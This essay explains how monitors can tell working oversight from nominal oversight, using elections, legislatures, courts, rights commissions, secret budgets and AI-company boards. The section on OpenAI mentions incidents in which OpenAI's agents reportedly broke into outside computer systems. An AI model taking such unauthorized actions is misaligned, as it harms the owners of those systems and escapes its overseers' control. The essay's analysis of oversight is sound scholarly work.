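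AltaVista, the best-known independent count, had scanned 352 sheets by midnight, about 35 per cent of the number it eventually used. A random sample of that size would clearly show a lead of more than 30 points, but the early sheets may not be typical, because those from remote places or from stations where officials obstruct witnesses take longer to arrive. AltaVista published its estimate on the afternoon of 30 July, a day and a half after the council had declared Maduro the winner. A count published that late can still expose the fraud, but the delay gives the ruler time to organise his supporters around a false result.

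### Observers

Observers can reduce fraud. Hyde studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, where foreign observers visited a nearly random selection of polling stations. In the first round, the incumbent's vote share was about six percentage points lower at the stations they visited than elsewhere. But this comparison can't show whether the observers prevented cheating or displaced it to other stations.

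In 2008, Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln sent observers to randomly chosen registration centres in Ghana, where inflated voter registers were a known problem. In districts with observers, the number of registered voters grew about a sixth less in the areas the observers covered than in the others. Some of the registrations they deterred seem to have moved to nearby areas without observers. An observer mission should therefore compare the places it visited with distant ones as well as neighbouring ones, and keep its list of locations secret for as long as it can.

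Some election observers help the government by endorsing plainly flawed elections. Sarah Bush, Christina Cottiero and Lauren Prather link the spread of such missions to closer cooperation among authoritarian governments. Maria Debre and Lee Morgenbesser call these groups shadow observers, and argue that autocratic governments use them to make their elections look legitimate. The observers' praise also confuses the public, who hear conflicting verdicts. A monitor can check whether a mission arrived weeks before the vote, stayed for the count and published its methods, and whether it has ever criticised an election held by one of its members or funders.

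Observers did criticise a member state after Tanzania's election of 29 October 2025. The electoral commission gave President Samia Suluhu Hassan almost 98 per cent of the vote on a turnout of about 87 per cent, up from about 51 per cent five years earlier. The leader of the main opposition party, Tundu Lissu, was in jail on a treason charge, and the commission had excluded his party. On election day the authorities cut off the internet. The observer mission of the Southern African Development Community, a regional organisation that includes Tanzania, concluded that voters in most areas could not express their democratic will. The African Union's mission reported ballot stuffing and said the election did not meet the Union's standards.

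These judgements deserve particular weight because both organisations consist of governments, which seldom criticise one another's elections so openly. The rise in turnout of more than 30 points is also suspicious, because an election without serious rivals usually attracts fewer voters.

### What an accurate count can hide

An accurate count shows only how people voted among the candidates on offer. In Venezuela the council refused to register María Corina Machado, who had won the opposition's primary, and then failed to register her chosen substitute, citing a technical problem. The Carter Center also reports that the authorities disqualified 19 opposition leaders and officials in the first seven months of 2024, and that television overwhelmingly favoured Maduro. The ruling party ran checkpoints near some polling stations, which put pressure on voters. Tally sheets record none of this.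 González, the opposition's third choice, won despite these obstacles, but a slightly less unpopular president might have won the same election on an honest count.

In Venezuela's 2013 presidential election, Maduro beat Henrique Capriles by 1.5 points. Capriles alleged fraud, and the electoral council eventually had all the ballot slips counted by hand, which matched the machine count. Kronick accepts that the count was right, but notes that the government had intimidated opposition voters and spent public money on the campaign. With so small a margin, these tactics could have decided the result.

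To judge these advantages, a monitor has to start long before polling day, listing the rivals who might have won, finding out what happened to each, and checking the rules on who may vote. Fear is harder to measure, since frightened people may lie to pollsters and governments can fabricate polls. Votes cast abroad offer a partial check because the ruler has less power to punish people there, although emigrants may have left because they disliked him. About a fifth of Venezuelans have emigrated, according to Kronick, but MOE Colombia counted only 69,211 registered voters abroad in 2024. The council's rules had kept most other emigrants off the register.

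## Telling working oversight from nominal oversight

Even an honest election only decides who governs, so between elections a legislature, court, watchdog or auditor has to constrain the ruler. In a company, the board has to do this. Oversight is nominal when such a body exists but cannot constrain the actor it watches. To detect this, a monitor compares the body's legal powers with how it has used them.

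China's constitution allows the National People's Congress to reject laws and remove the president. In Table.Media's *The People's Congress has never rejected anything*, Changhao Wei, who tracks Chinese legislation on his website, describes how little the Congress has used such powers.

The power to block a government can constrain it even when that power goes unused. Tony Blair's government lost no votes in the House of Commons between May 1997 and November 2005, yet few people would call Parliament powerless in those years. Ministers counted their supporters beforehand and softened bills they might otherwise have lost.

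### Form without function

Some countries receive development aid for decades and still have governments that struggle to carry out basic tasks. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) attributes this partly to "isomorphic mimicry", in which a weak state can gain money and respect by copying the outward forms of a strong one, much as a harmless snake can gain protection by looking like a venomous one. A later book chapter by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, also titled *Looking like a state*, describes this as "looks like" taking the place of "does".

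A government can pass a law creating an anti-corruption agency within a year, and a lender can easily confirm that the law exists. Building an agency that prosecutes ministers takes much longer, and the ministers have strong reasons to prevent it. Oversight can therefore exist only on paper even if nobody planned to deceive anyone. Malawi's new accounting software, for example, satisfied the country's donors but did not stop the Cashgate thefts.

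Pritchett and colleagues also describe "premature load bearing", in which outsiders expect far too much of a new institution and so undermine it. An overseer may therefore fail because it is weak rather than captured. An overloaded court is slow with everybody's cases, whereas a captured one is slow mainly with cases against the government. Comparing how an overseer treats the actor it watches with how it treats everyone else can help a monitor distinguish weakness from capture.

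### Four tests of an overseer

A monitor can answer the first two of these questions largely from documents. The other two need a history.

1. Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the overseer? Refusing is safer for someone with a fixed term, a protected budget and a post that no single person can take away. The same goes for the overseer's senior staff.
2. What can it see without permission? An auditor who must ask the watched actor for each document will see what the watched actor chooses to show.
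3. Has it ever refused or reversed something the watched actor wanted? Criticism in a report does not count if nothing had to change.
4. What happened to the overseer afterwards? The refusal may not have lasted, and the people responsible for it may have lost their jobs.

There is good experimental evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment with 473 factories, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to about half of the factories, paid those auditors from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories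 went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

### Legislatures that approve everything

In 2018 China's National People's Congress voted by 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions, to remove the limit on presidential terms. Delegates used to dissent more often. Wei recalls that under Hu Jintao, who led the country until 2012, support for the annual reports of the highest court and prosecutor's office once fell to around 80 per cent. He thinks such dissent has become rarer partly because delegates are now selected more for political loyalty.

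But dissent didn't give the delegates much power even when it was common. In 1992 about a third of them voted against the Three Gorges Dam, abstained or did not vote, and the government built it anyway.

Votes also come at the end of a process that outsiders mostly cannot see. Marginal Revolution's *Authoritarian gridlock* (2018) reproduces political scientist Rory Truex's findings on how long Chinese laws take to pass. Some 48 per cent missed the period set in the official legislative plan, and about 12 per cent took more than ten years. A congress that only approved the leader's orders would be much faster. Truex attributes the differences to divisions in the ruling coalition and sudden surges of public attention. One of his cases is the Food Safety Law, which China passed in 2009, a few months after contaminated milk had made some 300,000 babies ill.

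Yang and colleagues compared 133 Chinese bills with the laws they became between 2008 and 2023, using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The bills changed more when the Party leadership or the public was paying attention, and less when responsibility was split among many agencies. The researchers conclude that the congress has become proactive in shaping laws.

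Heavy amendment of a government bill may not show that the legislature is checking the executive. *Authoritarian Amendments* (Noble, 2020) examines why Russia's parliament sometimes heavily amends the government's own bills. It attributes the changes to ministries that had not settled their disagreements before the bill left the cabinet and continued them in parliament, whereas the usual explanation is that members of parliament have some influence. If Noble is right, monitors may learn a good deal from a heavily amended bill about disputes within the executive and very little about the legislature. Edit distance can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it measures how much a text changed and not who wanted the change.

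Delay and amendment are evidence that the ruling group is less united than its votes suggest, which is relevant to how concentrated power is. They are much weaker evidence that the legislature could stop the ruler. To judge that, a monitor should look at the subjects on which the legislature makes no progress. WRVO (2016), an American public radio station, reported on Han Deyun, a lawyer and delegate who had submitted seven motions to make Chinese officials disclose their assets. He had given up three years earlier, and the Party had chosen to handle the matter through its own rules. Activists who campaigned for the same thing outside the congress had been jailed.

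By itself, a low rate of dissent is weak evidence that oversight is nominal. A powerless legislature votes almost unanimously, but so does one whose members won concessions before the vote. To tell them apart, a monitor needs the drafts, the name of whoever proposed each change, and some sign that the leadership had committed itself to the version that was replaced.

### Courts and anti-corruption agencies

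Courts leave a better record of whether oversight works than legislatures do, because they have to decide between two sides. In 2004 the Venezuelan government's majority in the National Assembly enlarged the Supreme Tribunal from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with its allies. Antonio Canova and other Venezuelan lawyers later reviewed more than 45,000 of the tribunal's rulings from the following decade and reported that none went against the government. Democratic governments also win most of their cases, since their lawyers tend to avoid hopeless ones, but they lose some. In August 2024 the tribunal endorsed Maduro's claim to have won re-election, under a presiding judge who had been a ruling-party councillor in Caracas.

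Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission shows why a monitor has to keep checking an overseer that has proved effective. The commission prosecuted ministers, and in 2018 it won a conviction against the speaker of parliament. In 2019 parliament made the commission's employees civil servants and required its investigators to get permission from a new supervisory board before tapping telephones. In 2021 the commission dismissed 57 employees after a civics test, including investigators who had worked on some of its biggest cases. The constitutional court struck down the wiretap rule that year, but the dismissals stood. A monitor who looked only at the commission's convictions up to 2018 would have greatly overestimated how secure it was.

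### Grading human rights commissions

National human rights commissions, unlike most courts, undergo regular review by foreigners. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions, a network of the commissions, grades each one against the Paris Principles, a set of United Nations standards on independence and powers. An A means full compliance and a B partial compliance. Commissions have a reason to seek an A because it lets them speak in their own right at the UN Human Rights Council.

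In March 2025 the alliance's accreditation committee recommended lowering India's commission from A to B. The Wire's *India's National Human Rights Commission Faces Historic Downgrade* reports the committee's concerns that police officers took part in the commission's investigations, that the government could install a senior civil servant as its secretary general, and that the process for choosing members was not transparent. Under Indian law, the commission also cannot itself investigate complaints about the armed forces, though it can ask the central government for a report.

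India's commission called the recommendation to downgrade it "wholly unjustifiable, unreasonable, unsustainable and arbitrary", according to The Wire's *NHRC India's Downgrade in Geneva Will Be a Humiliation*. The commission appealed, with support from the commissions of Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe (Human Rights Watch, *GANHRI Bureau Must Uphold SCA's Downgrade Recommendation for the NHRCI*, 2025). Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Members Should Sustain Pressure for Reforms* (2026) reports that the alliance's governing bureau rejected the appeal but sent the case back to the accreditation committee.

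The reviewers are slow to act. They deferred a decision on India in 2016, granted an A in 2017, and deferred again in 2023 and 2024. For most of that time, India's listed grade was an A. The reviewers also come from other commissions, some of which depend on their governments, so they may hesitate to set a strict precedent. A recommended downgrade is therefore stronger evidence than an A, much as the African Union's criticism of Tanzania's election was stronger evidence than its praise would have been.

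Low grades also go to countries that are smaller or have less prominent critics. MENA Rights Group's *Iraq's National Human Rights Institution downgraded over ineffectiveness concerns* (2025) reports that the committee recommended a B for Iraq's commission after a special review in October 2025.

The reviews mostly concern appointments, staffing and legal powers, which a government can reform on paper. India could replace the police investigators, publish its selection criteria and regain a secure A, while its commission still avoided the cases the government cares about. The reviews would then have led to isomorphic mimicry, which they are designed to detect.

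### OpenAI's board and what replaced it

In November 2023, OpenAI's board looked unusually independent. A non-profit whose directors owed no duty to investors controlled the company, and those directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

Altman was back four days after OpenAI's directors removed him. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, after which most of those directors left. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

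A monitor who looked only at documents would have judged OpenAI's board strong. Its weak point on paper was its access to information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The board did act against Altman's wishes by removing him, but the decision was reversed in less than a week, and three of the four directors behind it lost their seats.

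Altman's reinstatement does not show that he was beyond control. An independent review by a law firm found that trust between him and the board had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal. The directors gave the staff few reasons for their decision, and it might have survived if they had explained it better. The people who overruled the board were largely employees, who are also a check on a chief executive. They used their power to bring him back in 2023, but they could have used it against him.

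OpenAI has since changed its structure. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 per cent of the company. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a Class N share would let the Foundation control the company's board even if it sold that stake. Bracy campaigns for stricter conditions on OpenAI, but the power she describes here is one the Foundation would want.

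The OpenAI Foundation can choose the company's directors, but when the restructuring took effect in October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. Directors provide little oversight of themselves, regardless of the shares they hold.

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the committee has the final say on releasing new models and that Kolter had not commented publicly on a recent series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems. He might have been pressing the company in private. A monitor would need to know whether the committee has ever stopped or delayed a release that management wanted, but the committee's minutes are not public.

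Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, is hard to describe as compliant. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Appointing a critic carries some risk for a company, since he could resign in public. But Christiano is one member of the committee, and Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself.

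A committee like this also depends on what employees tell it. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that investigated one of the break-ins. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that the way the company handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. This is their own account, and they acknowledge that others exist. A monitor can't tell from the letter whether the dismissals were justified, but can watch how the committee responds. If outsiders can see no response, employees will have less reason to bring the committee the next problem.

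Some of OpenAI's overseers don't depend on the company for their jobs or pay. California's attorney general attached conditions to its restructuring and was investigating the company by July 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026).

At Anthropic, a rival developer that sold shares to the public in November 2026, an independent trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it elects. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports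 that the company's president, who is the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. On paper, the trust is more independent than OpenAI's Foundation was in October 2025, but OpenAI's first board also looked independent on paper, and only a conflict showed how little support it had.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four things:

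- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The accord also names no auditors and does not settle what they must test.

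Under the accord, each company can choose its auditor, pay it, decide by contract what it may see, and replace it the following year, much as Gujarat's factories once did. American companies with public shares have stricter rules, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about 25 million dollars for auditing and 27 million for other work. Now a committee of independent directors has to hire the financial auditor, and a separate public body inspects the auditors. The accord has a board committee but no such inspector.

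CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and that each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027. A missed date would be easy to notice, but meeting both would show only that the auditor and the committee exist.

The government might still put some force behind the accord. In October, Trump created an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton says the government must make sure the companies' commitments lead to action, and that his group is considering mandatory incident reporting. The task force has until about 1 February 2027 to send the president its recommendations. But El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super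 Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the documents released by early October that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

Once the auditors start work, a monitor should ask each company who signed the auditor's contract, whether the auditor may publish without the company's approval, and whether the auditor has tested unreleased models. A monitor would learn more from an auditor's resignation, or from a company changing auditors after a bad report, than from a year of favourable summaries.

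### How a watched actor can pass the tests

Rules on appointment protect whoever holds the post. A ruler who expects to lose power can give a loyal judge a twelve-year term, which makes the judge independent of the next government. So besides the rules, a monitor should look at the careers of the people appointed and who held office when they were chosen.

Rights of access can be just as misleading. A government or firm can grant an overseer full access and then answer requests slowly, send a hundred thousand pages, or move sensitive discussions to a body the overseer doesn't cover. The dates when the overseer requested and received documents are a better guide to its access than the statute.

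Refusals are easy to stage, because a ruler can let the legislature or court defeat him on something he doesn't care about. The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects the evidence. It assumes that a monitor starts out thinking an overseer is equally likely to be working or nominal, then looks at ten years of the overseer's decisions.

| What the monitor sees in ten years | Chance if the overseer works | Chance if it is nominal | Chance if it is nominal and the ruler stages harmless defeats | Chance that it works, if rulers do not stage defeats | Chance that it works, if they do |
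|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defeats for the ruler | 30% | 60% | 20% | 33% | 60% |
| Only harmless defeats | 30% | 38% | 78% | 44% | 28% |
| At least one costly defeat | 40% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 95% |

When rulers don't stage defeats, a few harmless defeats by an oversight body are a slightly better sign that oversight works than none. Once rulers know that monitors count defeats, they may stage harmless ones, which then become a bad sign. A defeat on something the ruler wants remains strong evidence of working oversight in both cases, because he can't fake it without giving up what he wants.

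Reprisals can be slow and hard to recognise. A government may wait for an inconvenient judge's term to end, promote her to a post without power, or reduce her staff as part of general budget cuts. An overseer who never refuses anything will suffer no reprisals, so the absence of reprisals is weak evidence that oversight works. Comparing what happened to officials who refused with what happened to colleagues who went along helps to reveal reprisals.

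All this makes nominal oversight easier to prove than working oversight. Tens of thousands of rulings with none against the government are close to proof of capture, but a well-designed board that has never had to refuse anything important may or may not do so when it needs to. The monitor can prepare by writing down in advance what the watched actor most wants, such as a third term or the release of a particular model, because after a defeat the actor can claim either that the point was vital or that it never mattered.

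## Estimating secret budgets and classified programmes

A legislature, court or board cannot refuse what it does not know about. Governments classify some of their programmes and budgets, usually lawfully, so a monitor has to estimate what the published record leaves out.

### Why governments keep secrets, and from whom

Officials who defend secrecy usually point to sources, methods and surprise. An informer may die if the government he reports to publishes what he told it. A method can stop working once its targets learn of it. In 1927, for example, British ministers read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament, and Moscow switched to ciphers that Britain could not break. A raid is more likely to fail if the other side expects it.

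Officials have also argued that publishing even a total helps an enemy, because a sudden rise suggests an expensive new project has begun. But the United States has published the total cost of its national intelligence programme every year since 2007, which suggests the officials overstated the danger. Russia has also used secrecy to shield its economy from sanctions. According to the Reuters journalists Korsunskaya and Bryanski, this is why, in May 2022, the government stopped publishing data on how it carries out its budget.

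These are good reasons to keep information from foreigners but weaker ones to keep it from a country's own judges and legislators, even though each extra reader makes a leak a little more likely. A ruler with a secret budget can pay for surveillance or a personal guard without anyone having a chance to refuse the money. A monitor therefore needs to find out how large the secret part of the budget is and who outside the ruler's circle knows what is in it. In Russia, the circle can be small. Korsunskaya and Bryanski report that the draft budget for 2025, in which 85 per cent of defence spending was classified, surprised even the central bank.

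### Subtracting the published items from the total

The simplest estimate of a secret budget is the government's published total spending minus the items it lists. Kommersant's *Доля закрытых расходов бюджета стала рекордной с 2005 года* (2024) applies this method to Russia's spending in 2023. Cooper's *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, applies it to the 2025 budget as amended that June. *War Spending Pushes Russia's Classified Budget Outlays to Post-Soviet High* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports an estimate by the Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research centre, of what Russia actually spent in 2025.

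| Russian federal budget, trillions of roubles | Total | Published items | Remainder | Classified share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, spent | 32.35 | 25.0 | 7.33 | 22.6% | Kommersant |
| 2025, planned | 42.30 | 29.77 | 12.53 | 29.6% | Cooper |
| 2025, spent | 42.9 | 30.6 | 12.3 | 28.6% | Gaidar Institute, in The Moscow Times |

The share has nearly doubled since 2021, the last full year before the invasion of Ukraine, when it was 15.1 per cent. The estimate for 2025 is inexact. The Gaidar Institute calls its information "fragmentary", and its figure for open spending is about a trillion roubles lower than the one in the government's draft law. With the government's figure, the classified share would be about 26 per cent.

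Subtracting the published items from each chapter's total gives a better idea of where the secret money goes. In Cooper's figures for 2025, the "National defence" chapter came to 13.6 trillion roubles, of which published items accounted for 2.9 trillion. The remaining 10.7 trillion is most of the secret budget. He also found 242 billion roubles of secret spending in the "Social policy" chapter, rising to 594 billion in the 2026 budget. He concluded that this was military spending, which an estimate based only on the defence chapter would miss.

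A residual can change for reasons unrelated to the size of secret programmes. In 2016 the classified share reached 21.7 per cent, then a record, because the government repaid defence companies' loans early. Officials can also classify an item without spending more on it. The Gaidar Institute believes this happened to some social spending in 2025, when open social spending fell from 8.4 to 6.5 trillion roubles. Since Cooper found only 0.24 trillion of secret money in the social chapter of the planned budget, either officials classified much more during the year or most of the fall was a real cut.

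Spending outside the federal budget does not appear in the residual. Russia's regions set aside about half a trillion roubles in 2025 for payments to new recruits, and a similar sum for wounded soldiers and the families of the dead.

Subtraction also fails once a government stops publishing the subtotal. The Main Directorate of Special Programmes protects Russia's leaders and main state institutions. Its budget has always been secret, but before the war analysts could work it out by subtracting the emergencies ministry's public spending from the budget line the two shared. Cooper reports that this is no longer possible. For anyone monitoring concentrated power, the cost of protecting the leadership may matter more than the cost of shells.

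Cooper estimated that total military spending was 7.5 per cent of national output in 2025. He compared this with a statement by the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, that his ministry had spent 7.3 per cent. The match is reassuring, but it is not an independent check, since both figures ultimately come from the same government.

Russia's 2027 budget, which Putin has signed, sets total spending at 48.74 trillion roubles. Realnoe Vremya's *Расходы России на нацоборону в 2027 году вырастут более чем на 30%* gives 17.15 trillion for defence but itemises only about 2.1 trillion of it, as pay, purchases and investment. If nothing else is published, the secret part of the defence chapter is about 15 trillion, or 31 per cent of the whole budget. This fits a report by the news outlet Vyorstka, cited in UA.News' *Russia’s State Duma approves record defense spending*, that more than a third of all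 spending may stay classified.

The rise in Russia's defence spending is harder to measure. UA.News reports an increase of 27 per cent on the previous year, but that is relative to the 13.5 trillion that the previous budget had planned for 2027. Compared with the 12.1 trillion originally planned for 2026, the increase is about 41 per cent. Nobody outside the government can compare the new plan with what Russia actually spent in 2026, because the government keeps that figure secret, according to a Reuters report in Interfax-Ukraine's *РФ планує збільшити витрати на оборону у 2027 році*.

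Published budget figures can also mislead readers who don't subtract the open spending from the total. Meduza's *How does the Kremlin want the loyalist media to report* (2026) describes guidelines that advised pro-government outlets to begin with social benefits and leave out the 44 per cent of the budget going to the armed forces and security agencies. The local news site 76.ru's *Путин подписал закон о федеральном бюджете* (2026) puts the defence ministry's spending at 4.89 trillion roubles. That is a tenth of the budget, and evidently counts only the ministry's open allocation.

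Russia's parliament seems to exercise little control over the secret part of the budget. The government proposed 590 amendments to the 2026 budget before its second reading, 39 of them on classified spending, and the deputies approved every one. The 2027 budget passed by 396 votes to none, with 37 abstentions.

### Contracts, job advertisements and buildings

A secret programme still needs premises, supplies and staff, and the people who provide them often leave public records. In 2018 the researcher Adrian Zenz found 73 Chinese government procurement and construction notices for "re-education" facilities in Xinjiang. The notices gave details such as walls, watchtowers and surveillance equipment because officials were trying to attract builders and had to describe what they wanted built. Others located many of the sites in satellite images. That year China denied running such camps, then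 changed its regional rules in October to give them a legal basis.

In the United States, Dana Priest and William Arkin of the Washington Post used contracts, property records and job advertisements to map the secret agencies and companies that had grown up after the September 2001 attacks. In 2010 they reported about 10,000 locations and estimated that 854,000 people held top-secret clearances.

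Estimating a budget from such traces requires guesses. Suppose satellite images show a building with 120,000 square metres of floor space. At 20 square metres per person it would hold 6,000 people, and at 200,000 dollars each they would cost 1.2 billion dollars a year. If the floor space, the space per person and the cost per person are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about two. Such an estimate can distinguish a large agency from a small one, but it can't reveal a 20 per cent rise in the budget.

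Tracing a programme through public notices works best when the government must advertise for suppliers or staff. Once officials know that researchers read the notices, they can award contracts without advertising or remove notices already published, as Chinese authorities did with some of the Xinjiang documents, so monitors should save copies early.

### A leaked budget against the declared total

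Leaks occasionally let outsiders check whether an official total is honest. In August 2013 the Washington Post published parts of the secret American intelligence budget request for that year, which Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, had copied. The request totalled 52.6 billion dollars, the same figure the government had announced in February 2012.

The declared total was therefore accurate, but outsiders had been wrong about how the agencies divided it. The CIA had asked for 14.7 billion dollars and the NSA, which intercepts communications, for 10.8 billion, whereas many had assumed that the NSA's budget was the largest. A single total does not show whether money is shifting towards an agency that runs agents and covert operations, and such a shift can matter a great deal to anyone studying presidential power.

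This check covers one year in a country where Congress has to approve the money. The leaked document was the agencies' own request to Congress, so it could not reveal anything they had also hidden from Congress.

### How COINTELPRO came out

From 1956 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran secret operations called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". They first targeted the Communist Party and later the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. Besides watching people, agents forged letters, tried to get their targets dismissed from jobs and set groups against each other. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he read as an invitation to kill himself.

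Congress funded the FBI throughout its campaigns against the Communist Party and other targets. The bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told the cabinet about the Communist Party campaign in general terms in 1958. But a Senate committee led by Frank Church found in its 1975–76 investigation that attorneys general, Hoover's superiors, had learned little about most of the other campaigns. The committee counted more than 2,000 separate actions that FBI headquarters had approved.

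Activists and a reporter, not an overseer, uncovered the FBI programme COINTELPRO. In March 1971 eight activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, took its files and mailed copies to newspapers. One routing slip bore the word COINTELPRO, which meant nothing to most readers. Carl Stern, a reporter for the television network NBC, asked what it stood for, sued when the government refused to tell him, and got the first documents in December 1973. The unexplained name gave him something specific to ask for, which requests for secret records often lack.

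Hoover ended the operations under that name a few weeks after the burglary. They had lasted fifteen years without any insider making them public.

### Telephone records and limited briefings

After September 2001 the NSA began collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls, including who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. At first President George W. Bush authorised this himself. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side, approved it under a law on business records.

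The court relied on the NSA to describe its own activities. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers linked by reasonable suspicion to terrorism. In 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had also been checking incoming records against an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. For almost three years, its reports to the court had wrongly described the list. A judge who sees only the agency's account can enforce limits only when the agency reports its own breaches.

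American law requires the president to inform the congressional intelligence committees about covert operations, but in extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the "Gang of Eight". These are the party leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Bush's officials briefed a similarly small group about his surveillance programme. Those briefed generally cannot consult their own experts or tell colleagues, so they have little chance of organising a vote against what they learn.

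After one such briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice-president, Dick Cheney, that he could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, without consulting staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, which was almost the only way he could later prove that he had objected. Such proof matters because an administration can cite a briefing as if it were consent.

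Wider briefings did not solve this. In 2011, before Congress renewed the law, the government prepared a classified explanation for all members, but the House intelligence committee did not pass it on, so many newer members voted without seeing it. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme, could only hint at it publicly. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir", then added, "Not wittingly". Three months later the Guardian published a court order from Snowden's files requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' records every day.

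In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no case in which the National Security Agency's bulk phone-records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year.

To judge whether a briefing is real oversight, a monitor can find out how many people attended, whether they could bring staff and keep notes, whether the briefing came before or after the programme began, and whether those present could vote on its money. None of this requires learning the secret. Repeated warnings from a legislator who refuses to explain them also deserve attention. Wyden, for example, said in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government was interpreting the law.

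### The chance that a secret leaks

Secrets are harder to keep when many people know them. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a formula. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a year, by accident or on purpose, the chance L that it has leaked within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

If each of N insiders has an independent chance p of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses a p of about 4.09 in a million. With 10,000 insiders, the chance of a leak is 4 per cent a year and 33 per cent over ten years. With 100 insiders, the ten-year chance is 0.4 per cent.

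The formula has a small flaw. Its exponent should contain the expected number of leaks a year, Np, instead of the chance of at least one leak. Correcting this for 10,000 people would raise the result only from 33.0 to 33.6 per cent. The flaw matters more for very large groups, because the formula never gives more than a 63 per cent chance of a leak in the first year, however many people know. Separately, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) changed the equation for groups that shrink over time, but not the version for a constant group.

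A more serious weakness is the leak rate, which Grimes estimated from three secrets that got out. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated the rate from that.

- PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting internet data, became public through Snowden after about six years. Counting all 30,000 NSA staff as insiders gives 4.09 in a million.
- The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, came out 25 years after penicillin had become an effective cure. With 6,700 insiders, the rate is 4.20 in a million.
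- Misleading forensic work at the FBI came out after six years. With 500 insiders, the rate is 245 in a million, about 60 times higher.

Secrets that never came out cannot appear in such a list, so the true leak rate may be lower. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his other choices more than offset it, since he deliberately counted too many insiders. If only 300 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, its estimated leak rate would be a hundred times higher. Nobody has measured either bias, and three cases are too few to show which is larger. The table therefore gives the ten-year chance of a leak at both ends of his range.

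| People who know | At 4.09 in a million | At 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 33% | over 99.9% |

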